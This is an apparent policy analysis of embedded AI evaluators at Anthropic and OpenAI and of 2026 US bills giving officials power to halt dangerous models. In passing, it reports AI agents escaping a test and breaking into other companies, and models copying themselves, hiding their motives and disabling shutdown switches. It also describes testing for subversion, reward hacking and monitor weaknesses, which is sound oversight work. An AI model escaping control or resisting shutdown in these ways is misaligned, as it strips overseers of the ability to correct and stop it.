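The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents greatly strengthened the case for putting evaluators inside the companies, because a check of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) added that some dangers depend on the company as much as on the model. An outsider with access only to the model cannot find out whether the developer's monitors cover every copy in use, or how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is less informative.

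In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team such as METR. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is looser, because a company could keep it without giving anyone the access an employee has.

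### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff got company hardware, desks and the use of internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depends on the removed material.

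Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. It was in early talks with Hugging Face as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large numbers of free tokens from the companies. Its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because METR cannot do this work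 anywhere else if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

### What METR found

METR had started before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or some 28 weeks of work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

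METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's research had become and how much of the change was due to AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

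The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

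METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is fair but leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Readers can't do much to reduce that uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would also help a rival. But even a redaction limited to certain facts can remove most of what a reader would need to check the conclusion. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not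 discuss, and admitted that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing the confidential information.

According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. This strengthens an argument made in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When experts lack an agreed method, more of them need to see the evidence, and a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute.

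The same access also let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research greatly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

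METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No one with only the public report could have spotted the difference between the two versions, so this is the clearest benefit of the arrangement so far.

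In May, before its evaluators worked inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It had some non-public material for that review, but had more access in the newer work.

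Short visits have also produced results. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. On October 22, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses. Findings like these are easier to act on than a disputed estimate of research speed, because the company can fix the weaknesses.

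### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied misconduct in an open letter a week later. They addressed it to three of the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

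OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company was no more specific than that.

Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

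Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the policy breaches it found, and the researchers may not know them in full. A company is entitled to punish a real leak, and helping an investigation doesn't give an employee permission to hand over everything. But OpenAI could also have applied a vague rule after the fact to people whose openness had become inconvenient.

But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on which account is true. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. An engineer who sees a colleague lose his job over conversations with an evaluator, and doesn't know which conversations, will sensibly say less. This particularly harms embedded evaluation, because documents often don't record what people were worried about or which tests they decided not to run. Evaluators may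 gain little from working inside a company if its employees are afraid of them.

Written rules on what staff may discuss with the evaluator would help and would protect the company, but they would also let the company decide in advance what the evaluator hears.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, five and a half weeks after it defended the dismissals. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works on an agreed subject with the resources OpenAI thinks the subject requires. These can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

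Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will publish its results and can also publicly explain the limits on its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

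METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards, and can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR chooses what to look for, but only within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of the company's monitoring.

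Apollo's method should produce a clear answer on each claim, but it can miss a danger that no claim covers. METR's open search might find such a danger, but if it finds nothing, that result will be harder to interpret.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the shortest stay, six weeks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the lab will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is earning a reward without doing the intended task. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than assessment. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had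 turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

The assessors publish their own findings. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of a published report and may make staff more willing to talk, but it gives OpenAI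 the most control over facts that exist only in people's memories.

Critics mostly objected to the limits on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted Altman's promise of "employee level" access with a much more restrictive pilot. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge.

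OpenAI has a reasonable argument for limiting what each group can see. Four organisations with broad access would give thieves four more ways in, and METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believed they got no sensitive information. A narrow scope reduces this risk, but it also lets OpenAI decide what its evaluators can examine.

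| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected material for each subject |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Removal | Anthropic can end the access | Access ends with the pilot unless OpenAI extends it |
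| Power to stop a release | None | None |

METR takes no money from either company, so the threat to its independence is that they could withdraw its access. A four-month pilot makes that threat more immediate than an open-ended stay does, because an assessor hoping to be invited back knows when the company will decide. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledged that wanting good relations with companies had influenced METR's process and how it handled redactions.

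None of the new pilots could have produced much by early December. Even if Transluce had started its six-week pilot on November 13, the day it announced its agreement, the pilot would have run until Christmas.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, and Amodei had earlier cited the banking industry as a precedent. The two groups' daily work is similar. Bank examiners spend months inside a large bank, where they read internal files, talk to staff and learn things that never appear in the published accounts.

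Unlike METR, a US bank examiner acts for a regulator that can force the bank to fix problems. The law requires the bank to open its books, and obstructing the examination is a crime. The regulator can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers, and the bank can't dismiss an examiner who writes a harsh report. METR can publish a harsh report, but Anthropic could then end the arrangement, and METR could do nothing except tell people about it. This would remain true unless a law required such evaluators, as some proposals from the second half of 2026 would.

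*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and because METR had too few staff and was too close to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

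Gyges is right about authority, and Anthropic's October terms did not change that. The charge of closeness looks somewhat weaker after November, when METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and had hidden most of the key evidence. Still, METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to keep an evaluator who says publicly that its models are too dangerous.

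Examiners can also compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, while an AI evaluator has no equivalent number for the risk that a model will deceive its developer. However, legal powers do not guarantee a good result. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

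METR publishes its conclusions and flags what is missing, whereas US bank examination reports are normally confidential. METR has no regulator behind it, so publicity is the main pressure it can apply. Each redaction therefore weakens METR more than it would weaken a bank examiner, who can pass the full evidence to people with the power to act on it.

### What they could offer a government

Officials who lack their own experts could use embedded evaluators as a second source of information. In June, a team already inside Anthropic, with access to the model and its safeguards, might have tested within hours whether Amazon's technique worked on harder flaws. The team would have needed skilled hackers, though, and the evaluators who arrived in the autumn mostly study how models behave and how fast research is moving.

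Governments already get some help from these groups. METR advises the European AI Office under a small contract and works with UK AISI, which also helps fund it. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about AI agent incidents. Evaluators who have watched several companies from the inside could also tell officials which safety practices are normal and which developer has fallen behind.

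Evaluators would probably learn less if companies came to see them as informants. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury Secretary within a day and helped get the model taken offline. Developers may therefore prefer evaluators who have to ask them before talking to officials. A government that receives only the redacted report would not see the evidence behind the evaluators' conclusions.

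An evaluator cannot suspend a government order, and a favourable assessment gives the developer no legal protection. Evaluators could also lose access themselves. When Lutnick partly relaxed the June order, he exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved organisations, but METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees. Under a similar order, any of them who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents would have to stop using the model until METR joined the approved list or Anthropic got a licence for them. They would lose access just when officials and the company most needed independent testing.

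## July to December 2026: proposals to put access and testing into law

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Over the next week, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary stop a dangerous model, and AI company employees asked the government to help develop ways to slow the whole industry.

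The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28. Senior executives signed it too, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to back an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had said after the break-ins that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

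The letter asked for a brake but did not specify who would use it or on what evidence. Bills and plans from the following months are more specific about both.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23 with four cosponsors. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

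The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These developers would each have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models that the company uses only internally. METR had no legal right to such access when it began working inside Anthropic. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first.

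A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict or suspend the model. The verifier could not stop a release itself. The bill uses the same thresholds for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), commits serious crimes unsupervised, or escapes control.

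The emergency procedure has several steps.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information behind the order, and show that adequate evidence supports it.
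3. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable, but only on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

A developer could therefore limit the provisional order to 37 days by requesting a hearing immediately. Otherwise, it could be restricted for 135 days before the government had to make a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

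None of this would require approval before launch. A developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of deployment. But if it offered the model confidentially for security reasons, it could send the report to the Commerce Department and postpone publication. This exception would suit a consortium like Project Glasswing, because the company would still choose its partners, but the government would have a risk assessment by the time they started work.

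The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's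 Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* gives a revenue threshold of $500 million a year and a maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an order.

Sources differ on the bill's trigger. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", while Tom's Hardware describes a power to act when a deployed model causes such harm, which would be too late to prevent the first disaster.

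Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised the more basic problem that capable models may resist being switched off. Models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. The duty to maintain a working switch is therefore at least as important as the power to order its use. Neither would help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

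### Three plans from outside Congress

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, subject to compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever law the government used, so it could not avoid them by using export law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes requiring the government to go to court to block a model's development, internal use or release. A judge would then examine the evidence before the block took effect rather than months later. This offers the best protection against a rash order, but it could be slow in an emergency unless the court granted a temporary order within hours.

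The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June but change two parts of it. The NSA's director currently both sets the classified threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The plan would add federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while federal agencies kept the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on the functions organisations perform. A water company that was refused early access could then at least see which criterion it had failed.

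The research centres do not depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But that would not make them independent of the Pentagon, which would designate them and was fighting Anthropic in court.

### Amodei's five principles

On June 10, two days before the government forced Fable 5 offline, Dario Amodei had called for compulsory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought Trump's order should go further. His position did not change after the government used a different power against his own company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, set out five principles for a law:

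- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private bodies they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks.
- Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
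- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei's condition is that such decisions follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

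One way to enforce the speed limit would be to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The wait would not delay customers. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, so a 60-day wait from then would have kept the model out of AI research until April 25, but partners could still have started using it to look for software flaws on April 7. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

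Amodei opposes a general pause, which he thinks is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. To stop China from catching up during a slowdown, he would tighten controls on chips, block China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights and crack down on distillation.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objection

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

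Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and it has tracked general ability well enough to be useful in AI research for years.

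Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and instead use rewards to train it to write exploits, which might make the model far more dangerous while barely changing its perplexity. This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, but a cap could combine it with tests of dangerous skills.

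An agreement between competitors to hold back products would also raise the antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett identified in 2023. A law requiring the limits would largely avoid it.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | For how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Hearing; court after a final order |
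| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | Homeland Security Secretary | Catastrophic harm, possible or actual | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amodei's outline | Agencies or licensed private bodies | The government | Unacceptable risk to the public | Left open | A defined process, details left open |
| OpenAI's limits | Unclear | The laboratories, by agreement | Reaching an agreed limit | Until safeguards are adequate | Unclear |
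| Center for American Progress | Left to Congress | The executive branch | Left to Congress | Temporarily | Courts; perhaps Congress |
| ARI | Government, with outside help | A court, at the government's request | Serious threat to the public | As the court decides | The courts |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres | Nobody | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

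### June under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force on June 12, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic.

| | What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A phone call giving 90 minutes | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or a written reason for giving neither |
| Reasons | The letter did not explain the danger | The order must describe the danger and its preliminary basis |
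| Scope | Every foreign national, both versions | Any part of the model's use, or any group of users |
| Conditions for ending it | Settled during the talks | Stated in the order |
| Congress | No required report | A copy by June 15 |
| Latest expiry | None given | July 27, or July 19 if Anthropic had requested a hearing at once |

Lutnick would also have had to decide that Amazon's finding pointed to an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have replied that GPT-5.5 and several other public models gave the same help. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. The government could have used this to argue that a company can't defend its model by pointing to what another company's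 model provides. It could also have repeated its earlier point that the same jailbreak might unlock much harder flaws.

Vetted Mythos users might have kept their access, since an order can exempt particular people. But the bill does not require officials to choose the narrowest order that would work. It also sets no minimum time for fixing a problem, so officials could have claimed that 90 minutes was enough.

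The actual controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order, which courts generally could not review, would have covered the whole dispute. Anthropic would have received reasons, a hearing and conditions for getting its model back, but it might not have got the model back any sooner.

The bill would also make its emergency orders the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter sent on that ground would be unenforceable. However, Lutnick's letter cited emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary could send the same letter and call it an ordinary export control. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. To close this gap, Congress could extend this rule to any order that takes a frontier model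 away from the public on security grounds.

### June under Amodei's outline

Under Amodei's principles, the main decision would have come before June 9. The government, which had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, would have had to reach a formal verdict. Officials would have known that people would probably find some jailbreaks, and could have blocked the launch, asked for a stronger classifier or accepted the remaining risk.

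If they had refused, Anthropic would have lost sales, but no customer would have lost a working service. If they had approved, Amazon's report two days later would have been the kind of finding the approval had allowed for, and the government would have needed a reason to reverse its decision, which it might well have found. The outline gives the government power over releases and internal use but leaves open how it could recall a model it had already cleared. A law based on the outline would need a recall procedure, perhaps one close to the FRONTIER Act's.

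### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a powerful company would shape the rules to suit itself. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had made a similar objection to an earlier essay by Amodei, but from a very different starting point. Karpf wants regulation and agrees that competition could make AI more dangerous. But he did not think Anthropic's chief executive should decide how fast everyone else moved, because Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares.

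It is reasonable to suspect that the proposals serve Anthropic's interests. Anthropic already runs tests, hosts evaluators and publishes long reports, so a law requiring these would add little to what it already does, while a rival starting from nothing would have to set up all of them. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve the leading company's advantage.

Proponents answer that their rules would leave small companies alone. ARI limits its blueprint to a handful of wealthy developers, and the FRONTIER Act exempts companies below its revenue and spending thresholds from licensed verification. Amodei replies that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. A waiting period for much more capable models would also tend to restrict the leading developer first.

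These replies deal with the burden on small firms better than with the influence of large ones. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not easily extend it to a small company that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply. The Act's emergency orders would still apply to that company if training the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Capture could also happen through the verifiers, because each developer would choose its own, and a verifier with perhaps five potential customers in the country would not want a reputation for harshness. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, extra assessments when the government demands them, and possible loss of a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe. But it also makes verifiers immune from most lawsuits, which removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor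 to be careful.

### Political misuse

The Center for American Progress worries that an administration with the power to block a model's release could abuse that power without issuing a formal order. The administration could secretly threaten to block a model unless the company changed what the model tells people. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested.

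The usual answer is to require written reasons, deadlines, reports to Congress and court review. Proponents can add that refusing to pass a law does not remove the government's power, since it stopped Fable 5 without one. Clear legal limits would improve on an export letter that had almost none.

The FRONTIER Act has many of these protections but leaves a gap while an order is still provisional. The Commerce Secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, but also appoints that person and can ignore the advice. During the provisional order, the developer can ask a court to rule that the law itself is unconstitutional, but apparently could not claim that the Secretary was punishing it for criticism, the argument that won Anthropic an injunction against the Pentagon. An administration that wanted to hurt a company could therefore have up to 45 days to do so. Letting a judge suspend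 a provisional order on evidence of retaliation would fix much of this without making real emergencies much harder to handle.

### Delays for defenders

One objection to these proposals is that a security team gets no protection from a model that is waiting for approval. This applies most strongly to Amodei's compulsory tests, because officials could delay a release. It hardly applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which verifiers work continuously while the developer releases models on its own timetable.

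Amodei's supporters can reply that waiting also gives testers time to find problems that would otherwise take the model offline later, as happened in June. A law could also let vetted defenders use a model during testing. This would preserve Glasswing's main benefit but again raise the question of who chooses the defenders. Publishing the selection criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests, would make that choice easier to challenge.

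### Can the government judge the evidence?

In June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model like Mythos. A new law would not by itself give officials that knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a June framework for compulsory testing by CAISI. The framework's deadline would have let companies launch even if CAISI had not finished testing, so the strength of the requirement would have depended on CAISI's staffing.

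Most of the proposals would rely on experts from outside government. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed verifiers, the Federation of American Scientists would use research centres, and Amodei would use either officials or private testers. The Institute for Security and Technology doubted that a new private industry was necessary. It thought a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading laboratories to examine. That seems right if Congress pays for the team and officials can hire at close to industry salaries. Otherwise, private verifiers may be the only available people who understand the models.

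The government would still need its own experts even if it borrowed others. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to decide whom to believe if a verifier warned that a model posed an imminent risk and the developer disagreed. If the department had published its methods, it would have to apply them before issuing a final order. Those methods could come to include a shared scale for jailbreaks, like the one Anthropic was drafting with its partners.

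### The next Congress

Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that Trump would probably veto any regulation and that Democrats were unlikely to win enough Republican votes to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have so far met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

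Trump has preferred the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with six AI companies on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A bill based on promises Trump has already endorsed might be less likely to be vetoed than one based on Amodei's principles, but it would also be less likely to limit the president's powers.
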